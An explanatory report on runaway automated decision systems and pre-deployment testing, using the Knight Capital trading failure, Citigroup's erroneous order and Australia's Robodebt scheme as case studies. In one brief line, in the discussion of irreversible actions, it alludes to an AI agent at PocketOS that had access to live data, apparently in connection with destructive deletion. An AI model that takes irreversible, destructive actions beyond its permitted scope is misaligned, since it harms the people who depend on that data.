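# Runaway automated decision systems and testing before deployment

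## How errors grow in automated decision systems

An automated decision system is software that chooses actions and carries them out without a person approving each one. Trading firms use such systems to buy and sell shares, and banks use them to grant or refuse loans. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022), a guide for company boards from Australia's Gradient Institute, adds hiring, insurance pricing and welfare administration. Any of these systems will make mistakes, but runaway systems are the main worry. A runaway system is one whose errors keep repeating or growing because nothing inside it stops them. Testing before deployment is one way to find such a fault before it affects real people or real money.

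A system's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation. A programmer may write the rule by hand ("refuse any loan above five times the applicant's income"), or software may learn it from data. *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett, 2023) formally defines a policy π as a function from states to actions, so that π(s) = a means "in state s, do a". Its example is a power plant that supplies several neighbourhoods. The state includes the current price of power and the demand in each neighbourhood, and the actions are to raise or lower the price and, if necessary, to cut some neighbourhoods off. A price rise now changes demand later, so judging the plant's decisions one at a time makes little sense. A policy's horizon is the number of successive decisions, or the length of task, over which one judges it.

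### Advising and acting

Software that only shows a person a score or a recommendation falls outside the definition above. The difference matters because a person who actually reviews each case can catch an error before it does harm.

Governments differ on which systems their rules for automated decisions cover. Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision counts as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026, and Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes them as a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to permission with safeguards. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, Canada's federal rules also apply to systems that only assist an officer's judgment, for instance by presenting a score or a summary.

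A system meant only to advise can end up making decisions without anyone choosing to let it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Its key finding, which the legal publisher Chambers quotes, was that many employers with automated recruitment were likely relying on solely automated decisions without realising it. In a draft impact assessment that May, the ICO (2026) also noted evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

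Staff may also ignore a system's output. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a large pilot study in which randomly chosen caseworkers were given a tool for matching jobseekers to employment programmes and largely ignored it. Whether a system only advises or in effect makes the decision therefore depends on what staff do with its output.

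### Why good predictions do not guarantee good decisions

Many automated decision systems are built around a predictor, which developers usually test for accuracy. Liu and colleagues use two parables to show why accuracy alone is not enough. A person deciding whether to take an umbrella needs only a rain forecast, since carrying an umbrella does not change the weather. A physician deciding whether to prescribe a drug needs to know how the patient would fare both with and without it, but can observe only one of those outcomes.

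Let Y(1) be a person's outcome if the system helps them and Y(0) their outcome if it does not. A predictor trained on people who received no help estimates E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome without help for someone with characteristics X. The expected benefit of helping that person is instead E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X]. Choosing people by their expected outcome without help gives the greatest benefit only if the people chosen are also those who would gain the most from help.

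Accurately predicting who is most at risk sometimes fails to identify who would benefit most from help. A US programme scored unemployment claimants from 1 to 20 according to how long they were likely to stay on benefits, and required high scorers to attend employment and training services. The 2003 evaluation that Liu and colleagues discuss used a better prediction model than other states had, yet found that predicted time on benefits was generally unrelated to how much the services helped. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that one can still defend serving the worst-off first, but a more accurate score does not settle that moral choice.

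Acting on a prediction can also remove the conditions that made it accurate. Caetano and colleagues describe a model from the mid-1990s that estimated which pneumonia patients were likely to die, to help a hospital decide whether to admit them or send them home. The model rated patients with asthma as low risk because hospitals had always admitted them at once and watched them closely, so fewer of them died. Doctors recognised this in time, but a hospital that sent asthmatics home because of the score would have taken away the care that kept them alive.

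### Four ways in which errors grow

The simplest way errors grow is through repetition at speed or scale. A clerk who misreads a rule can get through only so many files in a day, but, as Caetano and colleagues point out, a single error in an automated process can reach an organisation's whole customer base at once. Their example is a faulty software update from Google in January 2016, which reportedly drained the batteries of many Nest thermostats and left their owners unable to turn on the heating in midwinter. Two larger cases involve the trading firm Knight Capital and Robodebt, the Australian scheme for recovering welfare payments.

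Errors can also persist through a feedback loop, in which a system's actions shape the data it uses to make or learn its next decisions. Suppose a bank's model wrongly rates people in one trade as poor risks. The bank refuses them, so it never learns whether they would have repaid. It trains next year's model on the loans it did grant, and those records contain nothing that would correct the mistake. A test on the bank's own records may well miss the error too, because the wrongly refused applicants are not in them. Predictive policing has the same structure, since patrols produce the arrest records that direct later patrols.

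The third way errors grow is that the system drifts into situations nobody prepared it for. Often its own mistakes take it there over many steps. Someone who follows memorised directions through a strange town and misses one turn will still find a "second left", but it will be the wrong street, and every later instruction will start from the wrong place. This is called compounding error, where an early mistake makes later mistakes more likely or more serious. Errors have more room to compound when the system runs for more steps, and research on software that copies an expert driver has worked out how fast they can grow.

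Drift can also start outside the system, when its operating conditions change. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a Google model that estimated flu outbreaks from search queries. The model was accurate at first, but by 2013 it overpredicted flu by a factor of two, and Google dropped it in 2015. The cause remains uncertain because Google released few details, but the model seems to have adapted poorly to changes in how people searched, some of which resulted from Google's changes to its own product. Writing during the COVID-19 pandemic, CSET judged more broadly that machine-learning systems were poor at both handling and detecting such changes.

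Finally, a system may respond wrongly to its own first error. People do this on a small scale when they reload a web page that is slow because its server has too many requests, since the reload adds another. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter in its book on running large services, describes how software can do the same automatically. In its example, a server that can handle 10,000 requests a second receives 10,100, so it rejects 100. A second later, the sending software retries those 100 on top of the usual 10,100, so the server rejects 200, then 300, and so on. Eventually the server may crash, which shifts its load to other servers. Cutting the traffic to 9,000 requests a second might not fix the problem, because the servers may by then be using their capacity on failures and restarts. One of Google's remedies is to cap retries at, say, 60 a minute, after which the software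 lets the request fail. The driverless-car company Cruise had a physical version of this problem in how its car responded after a crash.

### A simple account of harm

A rough sum is enough to compare cases as different as these:

harm = wrong actions per hour × cost per wrong action × hours until stopped

A hypothetical online shop uses software that grants refunds and makes 6,000 decisions an hour. After a faulty update, 5% of the decisions are wrong, which is 300 an hour, and each error costs the shop £40. If nobody notices for ten hours, the shop loses 300 × £40 × 10, or £120,000.

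A test before release that finds most of the fault reduces the first term, the error rate, to 1%. Requiring a person's approval for payments above £10 reduces the second, assuming that the person catches the errors in larger payments. A kill switch, which halts a system's actions at once when triggered by a person or a preset limit, reduces the third. In this shop, it trips after half an hour.

| Safeguard | Wrong actions per hour | Cost of each | Hours until stopped | Harm |
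|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | £40 | 10 | £120,000 |
| Test before release | 60 | £40 | 10 | £24,000 |
| Limit of £10 | 300 | £10 | 10 | £30,000 |
| Kill switch | 300 | £40 | 0.5 | £6,000 |
| All of them | 60 | £10 | 0.5 | £300 |

The last row is probably too optimistic, because 60 small errors an hour are harder to detect than 300 large ones. A kill switch triggered by total refunds might therefore trip late or never.

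Rollback, which means returning to the previous version after a fault, also shortens the time, and unlike a kill switch it leaves customers with a working service. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* recommends rolling back before diagnosing the fault. Every hour of diagnosis on a live system adds to the time the fault continues.

The calculation assumes a constant error rate, which holds only when a system simply repeats an error. In Google's retry example, the number of failures per second grows by 100 every second, so ten seconds produce 5,500 failures, compared with 1,000 at a constant 100 per second. With this kind of growth, doubling the delay before stopping the system more than doubles the failures. A single irreversible action, such as deleting the only copy of a database, does all its damage at once, so a kill switch comes too late. Limits on what the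 system is allowed to access matter more in such cases, as they do for the company PocketOS and its AI agent with access to live data.

### The usual order of tests

Developers can put a new policy through a series of tests, each closer to real use than the one before:

1. Recorded data give a first estimate at no risk to anyone, through off-policy evaluation: estimating how a new policy would perform from data collected under another policy, the logging policy.
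2. A simulation, or a staging environment (a copy of the live system in which engineers try changes before release), adds the chance to let the system act and to watch what follows.
3. Shadow mode, which in medicine goes by the name of silent trial, adds real and current cases, because the new system runs on live inputs while its developers record its choices without carrying them out.
4. A canary release adds real consequences at a limited price, by giving the new version a small share of live work first, with a rule for withdrawing it.
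5. Full use adds the rare cases, and the effects of scale, that a small share of the work cannot show.

Each of these methods can miss problems. Recorded data are useful only where the logging policy sometimes took the action in question. Liu and colleagues state the condition as P(D = d | X = x) ≥ ν for some ν > 0, meaning that every decision d must have had some chance of occurring for every kind of person x. If a bank has always refused a certain group, its records contain no evidence of what would happen if it lent to them. A staging environment is never an exact copy, and artificial traffic can itself cause harm. Google's chapter *Canarying Releases* warns that simulated load on a billing system might charge real customers. Shadow mode discards the new system's choices, so nobody reacts to them and the test cannot reveal feedback loops.

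Canary releases expose people to harm, but the exposure is small and calculable. If a new version fails on 20% of requests and receives 5% of the traffic, the overall failure rate is 1%. Google points out that engineers who monitor only the whole service may mistake that 1% for noise. They have to compare the canary with the rest of the service, much as in an A/B test, a randomised comparison of two versions on live users or cases. Comparing the whole service before and after a change is riskier, because results can differ between a Sunday and a Monday for reasons unrelated to the new version.

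### People also err

None of this shows that a person would have done better. According to Liu and colleagues, studies since the 1950s have typically found that statistical predictions match or beat those of human experts. They also cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which advising guided by student data raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points, though the software in that trial only advised the people who acted. Caetano and colleagues acknowledge that human decision-makers are subject to fatigue, bias and self-interest. CSET reports that studies have found racial bias in judges' bail decisions, and that algorithms have sometimes made the disparities worse.

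Delay also carries risk, because software changes include bug fixes and security patches. A company that extends testing by a month leaves known faults in place for that time.

A fair comparison is therefore between the software and what the organisation would do without it. Liu and colleagues borrow the term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for the manual rules and staff discretion that would operate if there were no model. In the invented shop, suppose that clerks would make the same 6,000 decisions an hour and get 2% of them wrong. They would make 120 errors every hour, costing £4,800, and nobody would report an incident. The software normally gets 1% wrong, which saves £2,400 an hour compared with the clerks. Its ten bad hours cost £72,000 more than the clerks' errors would have over the same period, and thirty hours of normal running make up the difference.

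Based on those numbers, the shop should keep the software and add the kill switch. But the calculation does not distinguish between errors. Clerks tend to make different mistakes on different files, whereas a software fault may affect the same kind of customer every time. A shop that tracks only its total losses will not see which customers are affected.

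## Knight Capital: a trading system that would not stop

Knight Capital was a US broker whose trades made up about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. For about 45 minutes on the morning of 1 August 2012, its software made trades that no customer had asked for, and the firm eventually lost more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, reconstructed the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled its case against Knight. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, so this account is the regulator's version of events.

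### How 212 orders became four million trades

The fault was in SMARS, a router that sent Knight's orders to the stock exchanges. A large order (the parent order) often has to be split into smaller ones (child orders) because no single exchange has enough shares on offer. If a customer wants 1,000 shares, the router might send child orders for 100 shares each, add up the shares as the trades come back, and stop at 1,000. Without that running total, the router would keep sending child orders.

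SMARS contained an old function called Power Peg, which kept such a total. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its live servers, where an order could still activate it. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to an earlier point in the SMARS code, which disabled Power Peg's stopping rule. Nobody retested Power Peg after the change. The fault did no harm for seven years because nothing activated the function.

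In the summer of 2012, Knight was preparing for a new New York Stock Exchange programme for trading small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. Its programmers wrote new code for SMARS and reused a flag, a yes/no marker on each order, that had once switched on Power Peg. They intended to delete Power Peg so that "yes" would activate the new code instead. Until every server had the new code, the same flag could activate it on some servers and Power Peg on others.

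SMARS ran on eight servers. Starting on 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time over successive days. A technician missed one server, and nobody noticed. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the work.

When the flagged orders arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly. On the eighth server, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending child orders no matter how many shares Knight had already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded the parent orders as complete, but that information never reached SMARS.

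The eighth server's fault turned 212 parent orders into more than 4 million executions (completed trades) in 154 stocks, covering over 397 million shares. That is roughly 18,900 executions per parent order and about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In another 74 stocks it was short by about $3.15 billion, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them back. The eventual loss averaged about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted, but this is only a rough guide because the loss also depended on the prices Knight got when it closed these positions.

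In terms of the harm formula, SMARS made about 5.3 million wrong trades an hour for 45 minutes, at a cost of about $115 each. The average trade involved only about 100 shares, so a check on the size of each order would probably have let nearly all of them through.

In 75 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than 20% of the volume and contributed to price moves of more than 5%. In 37 of those, they made up more than half of the volume, and the price moved by more than 10%. Because of these price moves, some other traders got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones.

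### Why the staged rollout did not help

Knight installed the code in stages. A staged rollout is usually a sensible precaution, but it helps only if the new code does some real work at each stage and someone checks the results before the next one. The new trading programme did not open until 1 August, so the servers that received the code in July presumably had no real orders of the relevant kind to process, and the code's first real use came on all of them at once.

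A canary release would have needed some of those orders and a rule for withdrawing the code. That morning, Knight could have usefully compared the seven servers that were working normally with the one that kept sending orders, but the SEC does not describe anyone doing so.

Ordinary tests of the new code would probably not have caught the fault, since that code worked on the seven servers that had it. The fault came from a difference between the system Knight meant to install and the one it installed. A test order sent through each live server before the market opened might have exposed the difference, provided that the order carried the reused flag and could not reach a real exchange.

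### Warnings and limits that stopped nothing

From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system at Knight sent a group of employees e-mails that mentioned SMARS and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". It had sent 97 of these warnings by the time the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not set them up as alerts, and staff generally did not read them as they came in. Anyone who did might have found the wording reassuring, because Knight believed that Power Peg was out of use.

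The firm also had limits, but none that could stop SMARS. The unwanted shares were piling up in an internal account, the 33 Account, which had a position limit of $2 million. If Knight's final positions of $6.65 billion had built up at an even rate, they would have passed that limit in less than a second. But Knight had not linked the account to any automatic control on its overall exposure.

Senior staff saw the 33 Account growing at the opening. Their main monitoring tool, PMON, showed positions only after trades had happened. It did not display the limits or generate automatic alerts, so anyone watching the screen had to remember the limits. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, as it was that morning. Because the account held positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

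Knight had other controls on orders before they reached SMARS, but those could not catch an error that began inside the router. One control capped an order's price at 9.5% away from the best price in the market. It did not apply to orders that arrived before the opening and were meant for the opening auction, and all 212 orders were of this kind. One of Knight's trading groups had software that automatically shut down certain strategies when they passed their profit-and-loss limits, but Knight had not done the same for the router.

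### When rollback makes a fault worse

Knight had no instructions for such an emergency, so it relied mainly on its technology staff to find the problem while the system kept trading. The staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. New orders still arrived with the reused flag, and those servers still had Power Peg, so they began to repeat orders as the eighth had.

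Rolling back to the previous version is safe only if that version can still handle what the rest of the system sends it. Google's general advice to roll back first and diagnose afterwards depends on this condition, which Knight did not meet. The old SMARS code had been harmless in July because no order carried the flag. By 1 August orders did carry it, so Knight would have had to withdraw the flag along with the code. Disconnecting SMARS from the exchanges would have been safer because it did not require anyone to know which version was at fault.

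### What could have prevented the loss

The SEC named several measures that could have prevented the failure or reduced the damage. Some are checks before release, and others are limits on the system while it runs.

| Measure | Type | When it could have worked |
|---|---|---|
| Retest Power Peg after moving the counter | Test before release | 2005 |
| Have a second technician check the installation | Check before release | Late July 2012 |
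| Treat the "Power Peg disabled" e-mails as alerts | Monitoring before the market opened | From 8:01 on 1 August |
| Compare orders entering and leaving SMARS | Limit during operation | Within the first orders |
| Link a firm-wide capital limit to order entry | Limit during operation | Once positions passed the limit |
| Have a rule for disconnecting a faulty system | Limit during operation, applied by staff | Within minutes |

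Having a second technician check the work would have been the easiest safeguard. According to the SEC, a double-check could have revealed the missed server and averted the event. A script that compared the code on all eight servers would have been more reliable, because it would not have depended on one person noticing another's omission.

A retest in 2005 could have revealed that Power Peg no longer stopped, but nobody ran one. Testing a function that the firm had abandoned two years earlier must have seemed like wasted effort. Deleting the function in 2003 would have made the test unnecessary.

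The check that most directly addresses the fault compares the orders entering SMARS with those leaving it. For a parent order of Q shares, the shares already traded plus those in outstanding child orders should never exceed Q. This check doesn't depend on market conditions or prices, and it would work whatever caused the repeated orders. The SEC also faulted Knight for having no procedure to halt SMARS when the system behaved abnormally. The check would have needed to trigger such a halt automatically, because at 1,500 trades a second, many trades would have gone through before staff could respond to an alert.

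A firm-wide capital limit is cruder, because it does nothing until the firm has built up a large position, but it would still have prevented most of the loss. The SEC did not say what figure Knight should have chosen, but even a loose limit of $500 million would have stopped the orders in about three and a half minutes if positions grew evenly. At the same ratio of loss to position, Knight would have lost about $35 million. The limit would also have had to count orders still waiting in the market, which Knight's existing position limits for its trading groups left out.

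Staff also needed a clear rule about when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Disconnecting SMARS would have delayed legitimate customer orders, and the router normally carried 1% or more of all trading in listed US shares. An employee who halts that much business without knowing what is wrong takes a personal risk unless the firm has decided in advance that it wants this done.

The SEC drew up these measures after the failure, when it was obvious where to look. The double-check and the retest therefore seem easier than they were, since a firm has many servers and many pieces of old code. Hindsight matters less for the comparison of orders and the capital limit, because Knight could have adopted both without foreseeing anything about Power Peg.

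### The rule that already applied

Knight did not fail for lack of regulation. The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, in November 2010, and firms had to comply with its first requirements from July 2011. It covers brokers with direct access to US exchanges. They must have controls "reasonably designed" to do the following:

- block orders that would take a customer or the firm itself past a preset credit or capital limit;
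- block erroneous orders, including duplicates and orders outside set limits on price or size, whether singly or over a short period.

A broker must also review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. The SEC found that the rule's general duty to manage risk extends to software, and that Knight had breached it by lacking controls over how it installed new code and over old code left on live servers.

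Knight had reviewed its controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule. The review mostly listed the controls the firm already had and confirmed that they worked. Neither this review nor the later ones considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The written description of the controls was so incomplete that staff had to spend considerable time correcting it before they could evaluate the controls. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate stating only that Knight had "processes" to comply. The SEC attributed this wording to an unintentional drafting error.

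An earlier accident had also given Knight reason to check its systems more carefully. In October 2011, after a weekend disaster-recovery test, one trading desk kept using the test data to produce automatic price quotes on Monday morning. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. The trading loss was far larger and had pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy (Los Angeles Times, *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine*, 2013). In July 2013 Knight's parent company combined with another trading firm, GETCO.

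### What European rules require

The US rule leaves most details to firms. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), often called RTS 6, is much more specific about testing and limits. UK regulators also apply it.

Before a firm deploys or substantially updates a trading algorithm, it must test that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways and still works in stressed markets. It must run these tests in an environment separate from live trading. The firm must also test that its software works correctly with each exchange's systems. A designated person must authorise the release, and the firm must record who made each change, who approved it and when.

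Tests in a separate environment would probably have passed Knight's new code, for the same reason ordinary tests would have. Other parts of the regulation address Knight's problem more directly. Someone designated by senior management must review any material change to the live system, although a reviewer who looked only at the plan would still have missed the eighth server. Before an algorithm goes live, the firm must also set limits on the number of shares or other instruments it trades, the price, value and number of its orders, its positions and the number of exchanges it uses. The Commission intended these limits to be cautious and wanted firms to watch new algorithms more closely, which is similar in purpose to a canary release.

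The regulation requires several automatic limits on systems in operation. Firms must block orders with unusual prices, values or sizes, and cap the number of messages they send to an exchange. They must also block orders that threaten the firm's own risk limits, and count every order sent towards the preset limits immediately. After a set number of repeated executions, the system must switch itself off until a designated employee turns it back on. At Knight, a cap of 100 executions per parent order would have stopped the router after about half of one percent of the executions it eventually made.

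The regulation also requires "kill functionality", the ability to cancel any or all of a firm's unexecuted orders immediately. To cancel orders selectively, the firm must be able to identify which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each one. Knight's staff could not quickly identify the source of the positions in the 33 Account.

Cancelling a runaway trading system's orders does not undo completed trades or stop the software from sending more orders. The regulation therefore separately requires arrangements for shutting down an algorithm without causing disorderly trading. After a successful shutdown, a firm in Knight's position would still have billions of dollars of unwanted shares to sell.

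Monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event. At Knight's rate, five seconds would have meant about 7,400 trades and an eventual loss of about $850,000. A firm of Knight's size could tolerate that loss, but it would stay that small only if someone acted on the alert at once.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a trader's mistake tested controls of this kind at Citigroup's London trading business. This time the software worked as instructed. The trader meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion, according to the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA, 2024).

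The firm's controls blocked $255 billion of the basket, but the remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm to be sold in portions over the rest of the day, according to the FCA's announcement of its fine. The trader cancelled the order after the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion, about 24 times the intended amount. That was less than 1% of what the algorithm had received, probably in large part because the gradual schedule left time to cancel, which Knight's staff did not have with their faster system.

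Citigroup used hard blocks, which reject an order, and soft blocks, which show a warning that the trader can override. According to the Bank of England's *Final notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited*, the order produced 711 alerts in a single pop-up window, of which 65 were hard blocks and the rest soft. Only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling, and the trader could override all the soft blocks without reading them. No hard block applied to the total value of the basket, though one would have stopped the entire order.

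The sales contributed to a sharp fall in European share prices, and two UK regulators fined Citigroup a total of about £62 million. The FCA also found that the firm's real-time monitoring was too slow to escalate alerts, LatestLY reported. Unlike Knight, Citigroup had automatic limits that prevented most of the potential damage. Its controls were weak where they relied on a person to read a warning or pass it on.

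### What supervisors found in 2025 and 2026

Recent reviews suggest that trading firms are now better at limiting their systems than at testing them. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money and found adequate pre-trade controls at all of them. Firms generally introduced algorithms slowly, and some began with small pilot trades that staff watched closely. But some had outdated or unclear procedures for testing and release, and some used simulations that covered too narrow a range of market conditions. The FCA later disclosed, in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), that it had required two firms to attest formally to their progress.

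The review sampled only ten firms and began with their own assessments of their compliance. Knight's self-assessment had also been favourable. The FCA followed up with requests for data and meetings, which makes its findings more reliable than the self-assessments alone.

Some firms in the US still have trouble setting limits. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers there, published its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* in December 2025. FindKnowDo's summary, *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026*, reports that FINRA found firms that had set unreasonable capital and credit thresholds under the market access rule. A firm can satisfy the letter of the rule with a limit so high that it would rarely stop anything, but a very low limit would interrupt ordinary business.

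European supervisors also found mixed results in a 2024 check of pre-trade controls, which the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) coordinated after a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets. Most firms had such controls, but ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) describes their practices as often divergent and "not always robust". ESMA now advises that a block does not count as hard if a trader can override it. For soft blocks, it recommends requiring a deliberate action from the trader, such as retyping the order details.

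The briefing also covers the kind of failure that ruined Knight. ESMA considers checking each child order separately insufficient, because every one can be within its limit while the total is far too large. It expects firms to compare the cumulative total with the parent order to prevent loops in the software that executes trades. According to the full text on the website of the Dutch regulator AFM, firms should also test the limits before using them, after any major change to the software that runs them, and after any event that suggests they are not working.

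ESMA also suggests that firms consider retesting a trading system after retraining a machine-learning component, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a major untested change. Its briefing is not binding, so supervisors in each country can decide how far to follow it.

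## Robodebt: automated debt notices

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that ran from 2015 to November 2019. It used tax records to work out who had been overpaid benefits, then demanded the money back. The software mostly worked as its designers intended, unlike Knight's router, which malfunctioned for 45 minutes after a faulty installation. But its rule was wrong, because it treated a person's yearly pay as if it had arrived in equal amounts every fortnight.

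In 2022 a new government set up a royal commission, Australia's highest form of public inquiry. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded in July 2023 that the scheme's use of averaging was neither accurate nor lawful. Its findings mainly concern the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme and paid benefits through its agency Centrelink, and the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy and law.

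### How averaging created false debts

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered a whole year. Income averaging fills the gap by dividing the year's pay by 26. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. Take the person's pay for the year from the tax office's records.
2. Spread it evenly over the fortnights of that year.
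3. Compare the result with what the person reported earning in each fortnight on benefits.
4. Where the averaged figure is higher, invite the person to prove that they did not under-report.
5. If they fail to prove it, demand repayment of the benefits that the inferred income would have ruled out.

Suppose a man earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and then loses his job. He spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefits, earns nothing, and reports all of this correctly. His benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100 a fortnight.

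| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual pay per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Pay per fortnight after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Correct cut in benefit | None, as he received no benefit | A$0 |
| Cut in benefit after averaging | None, as he received no benefit | A$450 |

His supposed income exceeds the allowance by A$900, and the A$450 is half of that excess. Over 13 fortnights, the A$450 adds up to a debt of A$5,850, although he owes nothing. The tax office's total of A$26,000 for him is correct, so checking the data for errors would not have revealed the problem.

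Averaging can also miss real debts. Suppose a woman on benefits all year earns A$200 every second fortnight and does not report it. Her benefits should fall by A$50 in each of those 13 fortnights, for a total of A$650. Averaging gives her an income of A$100 a fortnight, which is just within the allowance, so the method produces no debt. Human Services therefore could not have corrected the method by reducing every debt by the same percentage.

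### What staff had checked before

Human Services had compared tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt. The comparison flagged about 300,000 possible discrepancies a year, and staff had time to investigate about 20,000 of the highest-risk ones.

According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, a digest of the Royal Commission's findings, staff seldom used averaging in those years. When they did, they usually had the recipient's agreement and other information that made the result more reliable. For instance, if someone confirmed that they had earned a regular wage all year, averaging was a reasonable way to estimate their income for each fortnight.

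An internal memo from June 2014 proposed using averaging much more widely than the department's policy then allowed. It suggested promoting the change as relief for third parties, presumably the employers whom staff would otherwise have asked for pay records.

The department dropped these checks before it automated the process. Staff ran the first version of the scheme by hand from 1 July 2015, and the use of averaging rose dramatically even before the online system started in July 2016. The online system let the department handle far more cases. By Christmas 2016 the scheme was producing more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, an Australian law journal. Staff had previously investigated about that many cases in a year.

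In early 2017 the minister for human services brought back a manual step before any debt calculation that used averaging. This did not solve the problem, because a person who applies the faulty averaging rule correctly gets the same wrong debt as the software.

### Why recipients had to disprove the debts

Under the scheme, a mismatch became a debt unless the recipient could explain it. Some of the benefits dated back to the 2010–11 financial year. O'Brien and Chen (2024) point out in *Government Debt Collection After Robodebt* that Centrelink had previously told people to keep their pay information for only six months. The man in the example would have needed records of when his job ended, possibly from an employer that no longer existed.

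Even people with good records had trouble responding. Centrelink sent important letters to old addresses, and the online system for challenging debts had persistent faults. The early letters left out the scheme's helpline number, so people called the general lines and waited a long time.

A person might not reply because they never saw the letter, had thrown away their payslips or were too ill to deal with it. None of these is evidence of unreported income, but the scheme treated a missing reply as a failure to disprove the debt and kept the averaged figure.

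### Early evidence that changed nothing

Human Services had evidence that averaging was inaccurate before the scheme began. In 2014 it compared debts calculated by averaging with debts that staff had worked out manually, and the two amounts differed in just over 95% of cases. That figure includes differences of any size, so it does not show how large a typical error was. O'Brien and Chen write that most of the errors overstated what people owed.

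The department did little other testing at this stage. In 2014, Tenille Collins, an assistant director, expressed reservations about the proposal going forward without such testing (Macdonald, 2023, *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*).

Lawyers also objected. The June 2014 memo had said that legislation was no barrier, but the people who wrote it were not lawyers and had misread a provision that allowed averaging only in specific circumstances. Social Services asked its own lawyers, who advised later that year that an averaged debt "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". According to LSJ, there is no evidence that anyone passed this advice to Human Services at the time.

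Human Services learned of the objection in January 2015, when Social Services commented on a draft brief for the minister. The Royal Commission found that Human Services responded by removing the references to averaging from the brief. The later proposal to Cabinet stated that there would be "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March 2015.

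Human Services ran the pilot only after this approval. In May and June 2015 it tried the process manually on 1,000 people and then on another 1,600. About 60% did not respond when the department tried to contact them, far more than it had assumed when estimating the savings. Because the scheme raised debts against people who did not respond, this was a warning that most people's debts might go unchecked.

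The full manual scheme started on 1 July, so there was hardly any time to act on the results. Staff drafted a brief about the pilot for the department's secretary, its most senior official, but according to an e-mail from that November, the brief would not go to her. The Royal Commission considered whether she had heard the results in person and preferred not to have them in writing, or whether staff were afraid to give her bad news.

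### Why the scheme lasted until 2019

Further warnings came once the scheme was running.

| Date | Warning or inquiry | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2016 | A compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, told her managers that the process did not gather enough information to calculate debts properly | The online system went live in July |
| December 2016 | Public criticism grew | Human Services paused the online system in January 2017 to make improvements |
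| January 2017 | The acting secretary of Human Services asked for legal advice on averaging | The Royal Commission found that the secretary told staff to stop work on the request |
| April 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, found that the scheme complied with the law | The scheme resumed |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer, advised that aspects of averaging did not comply | In November the government stopped raising debts from averaged income alone |

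The Ombudsman's investigation could have ended the scheme in 2017, but officials misled his office. The Royal Commission found that Social Services first failed to mention the 2014 legal advice, then later handed it over with the false explanation that the scheme had since changed.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission reconsidered the conduct of six people. In 2026 it found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by intentionally misleading Social Services staff in 2015 and the other by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four, including the secretary of Human Services and the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet. It did not refer the two officials for prosecution, because there was too little admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

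The error lasted partly because of deception, but also because the software gave no sign that anything was wrong. Knight's router produced a huge and obviously unwanted holding of shares, but a false debt looked the same as a real one in Human Services' records. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Royal Commission's description of the system as "extremely rigid". Once staff had coded the rules, the system would keep applying them until someone changed them.

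The department's statistics made the scheme look successful because they counted false debts as correct detections. About 80% of the completed reviews that began with letters sent between July and December 2016 ended in a debt, including debts calculated by averaging income because the person had not replied. Critics called the remaining 20% an error rate, which the department firmly denied. The true error rate could have been far higher, and nobody could find it without checking the debts against pay records.

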